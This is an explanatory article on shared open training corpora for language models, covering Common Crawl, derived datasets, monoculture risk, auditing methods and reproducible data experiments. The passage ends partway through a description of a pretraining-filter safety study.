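# Shared open training datasets: the benefits of common scrutiny and the risk of common failure

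## What shared training datasets are, and the choice they pose

A shared training dataset is a body of text that its makers publish openly and several developers use to build language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most of the large ones derive from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small American non-profit of the same name has been filling since 2008. Because the text is public, anyone can search it, count what it contains, report faults, or train a second model on it to check a result from the first. But every developer who uses the text also gets its faults.

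### Some terms

A corpus is a collection of text assembled to train language models, and a shared corpus is an openly published one that several developers train on, whole or in part. Developers measure corpora in tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text from the ones before it. Token counts from different projects are only roughly comparable, because projects use different software to split text into tokens.

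Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through trillions of tokens of general text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. The later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that pretraining "consumes documents" and post-training "consumes tasks". Hall also argues that the open projects have a huge common stock of documents but nothing comparable for tasks, which is why discussion of shared datasets is mostly about pretraining.

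Models now also help make the data. Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote or rewrote. A teacher model is one whose outputs or ratings developers use to create or select another model's training data. For example, in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (December 2026), Liang gave a large language model a plain-language description of useful training text and had it clean up or discard raw web pages. Doing this for the whole web would be too expensive, so Liang trained a chain of small models to imitate this teacher. Their decisions about what to keep matched the teacher's 94.6% of the time, and they selected 17.1 trillion tokens. Anyone who trains on that corpus depends on the teacher's judgment, even if they never use the teacher itself.

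### Common Crawl

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after several years at Google. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), Elbaz worried that the amount of data Google held would make it a "monopoly of innovation", and he wanted small companies and researchers to have the kind of web crawl that only search companies could afford. He did not plan for the archive to be used to train AI, and for most of its history its users were researchers from various fields.

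Elbaz still chairs the board, and the Elbaz family foundation supplies most of the money. Rich Skrenta, who created the search engine blekko, has been executive director since 2023. Common Crawl has a staff of about 18. Amazon hosts the files under a sponsorship program, so downloads are free. By Common Crawl's own account, the archive holds more than 10 pebibytes of data and over 300 billion pages.

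Common Crawl releases a new crawl roughly once a month. *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the latest, which covers two weeks of November and contains 2.20 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. About 768 million of the addresses were new. The other two thirds had appeared in earlier crawls, so anyone who combines many crawls gets many pages several times over.

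The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) warns that Common Crawl's archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. The crawler favors sites that many other sites link to, so pages by and for communities at the margins of the web are less likely to be included. English dominates the archive, and some large sites block the crawler. Common Crawl also deliberately leaves in hate speech because some researchers want to study it.

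At least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of the archive, according to a Mozilla count cited by Common Crawl. For GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that drew wide attention to the archive, Baack puts the share above 80% and Hall puts it at about 60%. Both are right, because the archive supplied four fifths of the tokens OpenAI collected, but OpenAI sampled its smaller sources more heavily during training. The largest companies run their own crawlers and publish little about what they collect, so the evidence that newer models depend on the archive is good for open models but thin for the leading closed ones.

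### From archive to corpus in four steps

A derived corpus is what remains after someone has cleaned a larger archive such as Common Crawl. The work has four steps.

1. Extraction strips the code, menus and other clutter from each web page and keeps the main text.
2. Rule-based filtering drops pages that come from blocklisted sites, are in an unwanted language, or show crude signs of junk such as heavy repetition.
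3. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies.
4. Classifier filtering runs a small trained model over the remaining documents and keeps the ones it scores highly.

The rules and classifiers are together called quality filters. This four-step sequence has become standard, though some projects skip steps or change the order. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, lists the same four steps in the same order for its Common Crawl text.

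Small decisions within a step can matter a great deal, as they did for FineWeb, a corpus that Penedo and colleagues at the company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Extraction and basic rules left about 36 trillion tokens. The team then removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once, which cut the total to 4 trillion. To their surprise, models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on the text before duplicates were removed. In a snapshot from late 2013, the tenth of the text that was kept was worse than the nine tenths that were removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. So they removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, five times as many, and produced better models. Further filtering brought the published corpus to 15 trillion. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to make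 choices like this one, and most people who download FineWeb accept those choices as they are.

### A short lineage

| Corpus | First published | Size | Raw material |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | 156 billion tokens | One Common Crawl snapshot, April 2019 |
| The Pile | 2020 | 825 GiB | 22 sources, one of them Common Crawl |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 5 trillion tokens, 600 billion of them released | Common Crawl |
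| Dolma | 2023 | 3 trillion tokens | Common Crawl plus code, papers, books and other sources |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion tokens | 96 Common Crawl snapshots |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | About 4 trillion tokens | Common Crawl before 2023 |
| Common Corpus | 2024 | 2 trillion tokens | Uncopyrighted and permissively licensed text |
| Atlantic-CC | 2026 | 17.1 trillion tokens | Common Crawl |

The early shared datasets are now mainly of historical interest, but they set the pattern for later ones. Google built C4 to train its T5 models and at first released only the scripts for making it. Running those scripts cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put a finished copy online and gave the first detailed account of its contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. EleutherAI, an open research group, built the Pile to rely less on web text. It included medical papers,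 court opinions, computer code and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and only 18% of the mixture by weight was Common Crawl text.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) moved the field back toward web data. It reported that models trained on web text alone could match the GPT-3 series if the text was filtered and deduplicated well enough. Researchers then competed to clean Common Crawl best. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) made that competition explicit in *DataComp-LM* by publishing a common pool for others to filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes the pool as all of Common Crawl before 2023, or 240 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline is the DataComp-LM team's own selection from it.

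By 2026 developers were combining these corpora. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open project Marin gathered 152 open datasets totaling 25.25 trillion tokens. Recent models with downloadable weights train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, so there is now enough open data to train one. Most of that data, though, comes from four producers that drew on the same few public archives: the research institute AI2, the chipmaker NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European Union language project.

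### How far an open corpus is a public good

In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can practically keep others from using it. Street lighting is a standard example. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, which grew out of a meeting of 30 dataset builders and scholars, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) argue that open datasets can be public goods because everyone can use them "without reducing their availability to others".

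Shared datasets fit the non-rival half of the definition, since a thousand developers can train on FineWeb without using any of it up. They fit the other half less well, because whoever hosts a corpus can take it down or trim it. Held points to the Stack v3, a collection of computer code whose publisher keeps removing material as authors opt out, so developers who download it months apart may get slightly different data. Rights holders can also press for removals further upstream. American publishers sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026, as Southern (2026) reported in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*.

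Licenses cause further confusion. Dolma carries an open license, but Baack and colleagues note that it covers the compilation and doesn't change the rights in the individual documents. They sort datasets into three tiers of openness and put the Pile, Dolma and FineWeb in the middle one, because these are free to download and documented well enough to rebuild, but not everything in them is openly licensed. Common Corpus is in the top tier. Most of the corpora that matter for large models therefore remain public goods only as long as their hosts, and to some extent the owners of the text, allow it.

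The economic definition also leaves out a downside. Each additional developer who trains on a corpus takes nothing from the others but adds another model exposed to the same faults. The downside falls on people who rely on different models making different mistakes, rather than on the developer choosing the corpus.

### Monoculture, and the limits of the comparison

This exposure is usually called a monoculture, a farming term for a single crop, often a single variety, grown over a wide area. In the 1840s much of Ireland lived on one potato variety, the Lumper. Farmers grew it by replanting its tubers, so the plants were almost genetically identical, and the blight that arrived in 1845 could destroy nearly all of them. In 2003 a group of security specialists led by Dan Geer similarly argued that so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one flaw in it could bring down a large share of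 them together. In a data monoculture, many models depend on the same data, filters or teachers, so one flaw can affect them all.

The comparison with potatoes is imperfect because a text corpus can be corrected after its release. Its maintainer can delete a bad batch of documents and publish a new version the next week, whereas a farmer can't change a potato strain already in the ground. But deleting documents doesn't change the models already trained on them, and old versions of the corpus stay in use. Penedo and colleagues remarked in 2024 that C4, by then five years old, was still a common part of recent models' training data.

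Unlike Lumper potatoes, which were clones, models trained on the same corpus are not copies of one another. Developers choose different model designs, mix the corpus with other text in different proportions, and do their own post-training. Two models trained on FineWeb have some training data in common, perhaps a great deal. The word "monoculture" tends to imply that they will therefore fail on the same questions, but that needs to be measured.

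### The two claims

The argument for sharing a dataset is that more people examine it, so it ends up with fewer flaws. Dodge and colleagues, for example, found machine-translated patents and benchmark test questions in C4, and showed that a list of banned words had disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. OpenAI kept its filtered web text for GPT-3 private, so outsiders could not examine it in the same way. Once a flaw is found, someone still has to repair it, and users have to switch to the repaired version. Baack credits Common Crawl with making AI more open to inspection, but also found that many developers reuse popular filtered versions with little care about what the filtering missed.

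The case against shared datasets is the risk of common failure, because any flaws that survive scrutiny reach every model that uses the data. Developers also have reasons to converge on the same text. Baack gives the example of BigScience, a large research collaboration that wanted its training data to be more open and more multilingual than that of the leading companies. It still included filtered Common Crawl text, because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. This argument has yet to establish that models trained on the same text make the same errors.

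A minor fault in Common Crawl's archive illustrates both the benefit and the risk of sharing data. Until March 2025, the crawler cut off any page at one mebibyte; since then the limit has been five. Common Crawl lists the problem on a public errata page and has eased it for new crawls, which is roughly the benefit expected from common scrutiny. But its archive files are permanent once written, so any corpus built from the older crawls draws on the same truncated pages, however good its filters are. The harm is probably slight, but the fault is a clear example of a common cause, a shared component whose flaw can make otherwise separate models fail together.

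Both claims can be true, because scrutiny affects how many flaws a dataset has, while sharing affects how many models each flaw reaches. A company that needs one good model will care mostly about the number of flaws. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first one's answers should care a good deal about how many models each flaw reaches, because the check can't catch a mistake that both models make.

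### Diversity within a corpus and difference between corpora

When dataset builders speak of diversity, they nearly always mean variety within one model's training data. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, combined 22 sources because earlier work suggested that varied text makes a model better across subjects. Their models beat ones trained on Common Crawl text alone on every component of the Pile. Baack and colleagues also list diversity among their principles, meaning that datasets should represent more languages and cultures.

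The variety within one model's training data can change independently of the difference between two models' data. If ten developers all train on the Pile, each has varied data, but they all have the same data. If one developer trains only on patents and another only on medical abstracts, their data has almost nothing in common, though each model will be narrow and probably poor.

Confusing diversity within a corpus with diversity across corpora leads to false comfort. A developer who adds a good new source to the mixture can fairly claim more diversity, and a customer may take this as some protection against common failure. If every other developer adds the same source, each corpus becomes more varied, but the corpora become more alike. Counting dataset names is just as unreliable. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a small model whose training anyone can audit, lists four public sources, but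 roughly 80% of the mixture is web text from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. These are different selections from Common Crawl, and the developers did not remove the documents that appear in both.

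## Documenting and auditing an open corpus

An audit is a systematic check of what a corpus contains, where the text came from and what is wrong with it. Published audits differ in detail, but together they suggest an order of work. The auditor first records the sources and the processing, then counts what software can count, searches for known problems, reads a sample, and publishes the results with the exact version examined. Much of this method comes from two older audits. Dodge and colleagues documented C4 in 2021, and *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) ran 16 analyses on ten corpora, including C4 and the Pile.

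### Recording sources, dates, licenses and code

The first step is mostly documentation. An auditor needs the web address, crawl date and any license for each document, as well as the code that extracted and filtered the corpus. Baack and colleagues add that builders who use synthetic text should publish the prompts and models that produced it. They also want builders to explain what they mean by "high-quality data", because the phrase has no fixed definition and the filters depend on how builders define it.

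Such information usually goes in a datasheet, a document that answers standard questions about a dataset's purpose, contents and collection. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018. Baack and colleagues treat a datasheet, or a similar document called a data card, as the minimum. Elazar and colleagues object that the questions suit smaller, hand-labeled datasets. One question is whether each item has a label, which makes little sense for a trillion tokens of web text.

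A datasheet can also be accurate but have little effect. DataComp CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl. Its makers warned in the datasheet that the data very probably included sensitive material, and they intended it for academic research. But *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the license allows commercial use, and people have downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2.2 million times.

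Dodge and colleagues argued that documentation should cover the text that filters removed as well as the text they kept. They compared C4 with a version made without its banned-word filter, and estimated that the filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The estimate relies on a dialect model trained on tweets, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is very large. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups covered medicine, science and law. Nobody could have learned this from the finished corpus, so an auditor has to decide how much of the earlier data, back to the raw crawl, to examine.

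License records are often unreliable. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, compared the licenses on datasets with the terms of their sources. Only 25% of text datasets carried a non-commercial license, and 19% had no license documentation. But datasets holding 79% of the text tokens had a permissive or unspecified license while some of their sources prohibited commercial use. Software can't fully resolve these licensing problems. It can detect a Creative Commons link on a web page, but, as Baack and colleagues note, it can't tell whether the license covers the article or just a photograph in it. An auditor who reports that a corpus is "permissively licensed" should therefore say whether this describes the compilation or the documents.

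### Counting domains, languages and duplicates

Counting requires reading the whole corpus, but many processors can share the work. Elazar and colleagues counted web domains, document lengths, repeated phrases and exact copies. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. In the Pile, nearly 1% of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long, and these were mathematics problems that someone had cut to a fixed length. The counts also helped Dolma's developers find bugs in their first attempt at deduplication.

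The auditor has to choose what counts as a duplicate. Google removed all exact copies from C4, but Elazar and colleagues still found groups of pages made from the same template, such as phone-lookup pages that differ only in the number. Some duplication is also deliberate. More than 60% of the Pile's documents are duplicates, largely because its builders chose to repeat some sources.

Dodge and colleagues estimated where C4's pages came from by locating each website's server, and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, with the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Many websites rent servers in other countries, so server location is only a rough guide to where the writers live.

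Language counts depend on software that confuses closely related languages. FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, applies one recipe to more than a thousand languages. Its makers could not test every language, so they ask users to review the ones they care about. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) reviewed the Slovak portion, which has 26.5 million documents. They let an AI agent query the corpus and read up to 300 documents per run. A native speaker then judged samples of what the agent found, without knowing where the samples came from.

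The largest find was a content farm (a network of machine-generated pages) with 1.4 million documents. It made up 5.3% of the Slovak documents and 12.3% of the words, and in one 2023 crawl it reached 38.7% of documents. FineWeb2's own measurements gave little sign of it. The pages scored an average of 0.98 for being Slovak, none was in a large group of near-copies, and three other language identifiers agreed on 87% of them. The native speaker judged about three quarters of the sampled farm pages defective, compared with 8% of randomly chosen documents.

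### Searching for personal data and passwords

Auditors usually start looking for personal data with patterns that match any text shaped like an email address or phone number. Elazar and colleagues checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. In C4, 99 of the 100 email matches were correct, but in the Pile only 43 were, and in RedPajama only 30 of 100 supposed IP addresses were real. A raw count is therefore worth little until someone has checked a sample of matches from the same corpus. Such a check measures how many matches are false, but not how much personal data the pattern missed.

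Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a dataset developers use to train models that connect images with text. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it in April 2025 and ran software that flags names, card numbers and similar details. Many flags were wrong because the software mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so they inspected the flagged items themselves. They found credit cards, passports, driver's licenses and children's birth certificates.

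Their count of résumés shows how much work a reliable figure takes. The researchers searched the text inside the images for keywords and found 3,634 they could download. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake, and the researchers found a matching person online for 168. They scaled this up to the full dataset, with a margin for sampling error, and estimated that it contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people with a public online presence. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed résumés without the keywords. They also estimated that the dataset's face-blurring tool had missed real faces in at least 100 million images.

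Passwords are easier to verify because a program can try them. In *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025), the security company Truffle Security scanned the December 2024 Common Crawl archive, which held 2.67 billion pages. It found 11,908 credentials that still worked, spread over 2.76 million pages, and one key appeared 57,029 times. The title overstates the result, since the company scanned the raw archive and not the text that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained on. Many of the keys were in the code behind web pages, which text extraction is meant to remove, so a cleaned corpus should contain fewer.

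### Searching for toxic text

Word lists are fast, but they don't show how a page uses the words. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built searchable indexes of FineWeb2 in four languages and of an educational web corpus. When they searched a random sample of the educational text for "vaccines cause autism", the top result in one type of search was a parenting site explaining that the measles vaccine does not cause autism. The results for a rude German phrase for "shut up" included a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it.

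Classifiers read more of the context, but they make mistakes too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier over text from Dolma 3, a later version of Dolma, and audited 975 documents that the classifier had rated as severely harmful. Only 2.7% were severely harmful, and 61% were harmless, including chemical safety data sheets and source code. The audit covered only flagged documents, so the number of harmful documents the classifier missed is unknown. Deleting everything such a classifier flags will remove a lot of useful text, and reporting the flagged share as the share of toxic text will overstate how much of the corpus is toxic, perhaps greatly.

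### Searching for test questions

A benchmark is a set of test questions for comparing models. If the questions are in the training text, a model may score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. Auditors look for runs of text that appear in both the benchmark and the training text. They must choose how long a run has to be and how much of a question has to match.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) split each test item into overlapping 50-character stretches, one starting at each word, and calculated the share that occur in the corpus. They called an item clean if the share was below 20% and dirty if it was 80% or more. They built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile, DCLM-Baseline and three crawls from early 2025, and found non-trivial contamination in 12 of 24 benchmarks. The highest figure was 40%, for the reading test SQuAD. For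 reading tests, however, they searched for the passage and not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match there doesn't show that the answers leaked.

Other audits give much smaller numbers. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed every document in a DCLM corpus that shared a 13-word run with any of 12 benchmarks, which was 0.13% of the documents. That is the share of the corpus that contains test items, while the 40% from Xu and colleagues is the share of test items that appear in the corpus, which is the figure needed to judge a model's scores. Both figures can be right, because one web page can contain hundreds of test questions.

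Matching also misses reworded questions. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, removed documents that matched benchmarks, with a minimum overlap of eight tokens for questions, but acknowledge that paraphrased or translated items will get through. In *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 test items, and a search that also accepts similar wording or changed numbers found 36 more. The increase is modest, but a question rewritten from scratch would probably escape this search too.

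### Sampling and reading

Searches find the problems that auditors thought of beforehand. To find others, someone has to read documents, and the number needed depends on how common the defect is. If a share *p* of documents has the defect, the chance that *n* randomly chosen documents include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

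*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*.

For a defect in one document per 100,000, that comes to 299,572 documents.

| How common the defect is | Documents to read | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3%, as with the Slovak content farm | 55 | About 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 50,000 hours |

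Five thousand hours is about two and a half years of full-time work, in which the reader would expect to see three bad documents. A corpus of a billion documents would contain 10,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the reader always recognizes the defect. A reader who misses half the cases needs twice the sample. The reader must also sample at random from the whole corpus, because neighboring files may hold pages from the same crawl or website.

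Software can do the reading more cheaply. Šuppa and colleagues found that a language model could classify short excerpts for $3.42 per thousand documents, so 300,000 documents would cost about $1,000. But a model that wrongly flags one document in a thousand would raise 300 false alarms alongside the three real cases, and a person would have to tell them apart.

Auditors can also sample where defects are likely. If an easily computed signal picks out 1% of the corpus and all the defects are in that part, about 3,000 documents are enough. Šuppa and colleagues tried several such signals. From their best fixed sample, 300 documents with low language scores, the model derived four rules for finding bad text that were supported by the speaker's labels. The agent, which chose which documents to read, found two or three such rules per run at more than twice the cost. Targeted samples work only when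 the auditor has a fair idea of where to look. Both the searches and the sample can miss a defect that is rare and unexpected.

### Publishing the results

An audit result is only useful if others know which version of the dataset it describes. CommonPool is a list of links to images, and by April 2025 more than a fifth of the images in the sample would no longer download. Two people who run the same script in different months therefore audit different datasets. Dodge and colleagues dealt with this by hosting three fixed versions of C4, along with a search page and a place to report problems, but they guaranteed the search page only until the end of 2021.

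Auditors also have to decide what not to publish. Hong and colleagues reworded captions and blacked out images so readers couldn't trace the people in them. Truffle Security asked the affected services to cancel the leaked keys, and several thousand were canceled or replaced.

Šuppa and colleagues turned each finding into a small test that anyone can run on a new release, because a written report goes out of date when the next version appears. The full set of tests checks 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds because it uses measurements that FineWeb2's makers and others had already stored. The tests' thresholds suit a full corpus and can produce false alarms on a single crawl.

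### Whether openness brings scrutiny

One of the main reasons Baack and colleagues give for open datasets is that auditors and researchers can pursue questions that closed data rules out. The recent audits support this, since outsiders found the résumés in CommonPool, the working passwords in Common Crawl and the Slovak content farm. Sometimes a finding leads to a fix, as in BabyLM, a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that participants' models produced hate speech, that a later analysis found racist and sexualized text in the supposedly child-friendly corpus, and that the organizers released a cleaned version.

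But people can download a corpus without examining it, and each user can assume that somebody else has checked it. C4 appeared in 2019, and its first detailed documentation in 2021. The privacy audit of CommonPool came two years after its release, and LAION-5B, an earlier image collection, had been out for more than a year before a researcher reported child sexual abuse material in it. Elazar and colleagues quote a familiar complaint about the field, that "everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work". The problem is probably worst for smaller languages, since few people can judge the text and even fewer have time to do so.

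Volunteers could not read the whole corpus either. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 80,000 years to get through FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Most scrutiny therefore relies on software, with the error rates described above, and on people reading a very small sample. A clean result means that the tools used found no problems, but the corpus may still contain some.

Outsiders can't inspect a closed corpus directly. They can prompt the finished model, and researchers have made ChatGPT reproduce passages it had memorized, including personal details. This can prove that a passage was in the data, but not how common such passages are or that something is absent. A company may well audit its private data more thoroughly than any university could, and a carefully checked private corpus may be cleaner than a neglected public one, but customers have no way to confirm either.

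On balance the reply is right, but it shows only that openness allows an audit, which is a smaller claim than the one usually made for open data. Someone still has to do the audit and pay for it. One audit serves everyone who trains on the corpus, so the cost can be low relative to the number of people who benefit. The agent's runs on Slovak cost less than $3 each, plus the native speaker's time. A developer choosing a corpus should ask who has audited it, in which languages and which version, and should read a few hundred documents before training on it.

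## Using a common corpus to run experiments others can repeat

Researchers can audit a corpus to see what it contains, but to learn how it affects a model, they have to train one model, change one thing and train another. With a fixed public corpus, a team can vary either the training method or the data while holding the other constant, and other teams can repeat the experiment. Li and colleagues complain that before such corpora were common, researchers often compared models that differed in design, settings and computing power as well as in data. Nobody could tell how much of a better score came from the data.

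The smaller the effect being tested, the more closely a repeat experiment must match the original corpus. Baack and colleagues call a dataset replicable if its makers disclose enough for an outsider to build a substantially similar one. A similar dataset is enough to check a large effect, but a one-point gap between two models could come from small differences in the rebuilt text.

### DataComp-LM as an experimental design

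DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a competition in which only the data may vary. Participants choose one of five sizes and receive a random part of the 240-trillion-token pool. They select training text from it, train a model with the organizers' code and settings, and run the same 53 tests. A second track lets them add text from outside the pool.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Tokens to choose from | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
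|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion | 26 | $52 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 1.64 trillion | 240 | $480 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion | 740 | $1,480 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion | 3,700 | $7,400 |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion | 7,300 | $14,600 |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the H100 is an NVIDIA chip widely used for training.)

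One of Li and colleagues' own 416 experiments shows how the design works. Common Crawl supplies extracted text alongside its raw pages, and C4 and Dolma both used that text. Li and colleagues extracted text from the raw pages with two other programs, applied the same filtering rules to all three versions, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7 and the other two scored 24.1 and 24.5. The gap between Common Crawl's text and the other two versions is probably real, but the 0.4-point gap between the two programs may be chance, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs.

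The small sizes are useful mainly if their rankings hold in larger models. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data and found that scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at the smallest size and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. A student with a few hundred dollars can therefore get a fair idea of whether a method is worth pursuing.

Later papers have adopted the design. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted pages into categories and varied the mixture, while *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) chose pages by their position in the web's network of links. Both used DCLM's pool and its recipe for 1.4-billion-parameter models. But *Organize the Web* scored its models on nine tests from another suite, so readers can't rank the two methods from their published scores.

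### Open model families

DCLM compares finished datasets. To study how a model changes during training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. *OLMo* (2024), the report on AI2's first fully open model family, describes a release with more than 500 checkpoints and tools that show which text the model was trained on at each step. A researcher who notices odd behavior in the model can look for the checkpoint where it starts and then read the text the model had just been trained on.

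AI2 went further with its 2025 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It published the text, code, logs and checkpoints for every stage, including post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used these models in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* to look for the stage at which answers become repetitive. Few outsiders could repeat the whole run, since the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. AI2 therefore released a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining mixture for cheaper experiments.

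The Marin project publishes its experiments as well as its models. Kilaru and Hall (2025) call the project an "open lab" in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to their discussions, logs and conclusions, including mistakes that a company might prefer not to publish.

### Two odd mathematics scores

One of those mistakes concerned GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. According to Marin's account of its 32-billion-parameter model, an early version did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K. The score looked much more reasonable when the questions were formatted differently. The team searched its data and found the test questions in a mathematics bundle reused from an AI2 collection. Marin had changed its software to skip the file, but an older copy was still on its computers.

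Seeing the test questions in advance had lowered the score. The standard version of GSM8K marks each calculation with special tags, and the copies in the training data had none. According to Marin, the model had learned the untagged versions so well that it did worse when the tags appeared. Marin then repeated the last stage of training with clean mathematics data, and the score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. Marin also changed how it shuffled the data and later added some computer code, so the rerun doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the questions. But Marin has published the mixtures, so outsiders with enough computing power can test these changes separately.

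The second case, which has no such ending, concerns reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a program scores a model's answers and training reinforces those that score well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that random scores, which should teach a model nothing, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 21.4 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Correct scores raised it by 29.1 points. With random scores, Meta's Llama and AI2's OLMo 2 improved little or got worse.

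Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- The training method limits the size of each change to the model, and this limit may strengthen existing habits. Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code happens to help with mathematics.
- Qwen had already seen the problems, and training brought the memorized answers out.
- Strong models in general gain from this kind of training, since some models other than Qwen do too.

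*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen improved because it had memorized the problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new set of problems, only training with correct scores produced steady gains. These results are strong evidence that Qwen had seen the original problems, but they don't prove that memorization caused the improvement.

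With the training data, a researcher could search for the 500 problems. If they were absent, the second explanation would fail. Otherwise, the researcher could train a copy of the model without them and repeat the random scoring. Alibaba has not published the data, so outsiders can do neither, and *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) used OLMo 2 as a comparison and found no such gain. Anyone can inspect OLMo 2's data, but that can't reveal what was in Qwen's. Ettinger and colleagues cite this problem as a reason for releasing open models with matching reinforcement-learning data, from which they removed overlaps with the earlier training text.

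### Tracing an answer back to the training text

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and look for its source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* to do this. It finds the longest word-for-word matches between an answer and the model's training data, keeps those that are long and unusual, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they fit the conversation. For OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds because the system has sorted the text in advance, like a dictionary.

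In one example, OLMo's output included the claim that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data, so the user could open the source and judge whether to trust it. In another, a line in a Tolkien-style story matched fan fiction about hobbits.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's answer and a training document does not show that the document caused the answer. The tool also misses text that has changed slightly. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it fell 30 to 45 points behind another method at finding the source of code passages longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables. It explains a model's decisions even less well. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same method to moral judgments, 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning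 and only about 1% in the decision. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the training data and see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Safety experiments that change the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a shared corpus, DCLM, in *Deep Ignorance* to test whether a model could be kept ignorant of dangerous biology. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text and 50 billion tokens of more specialized material. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

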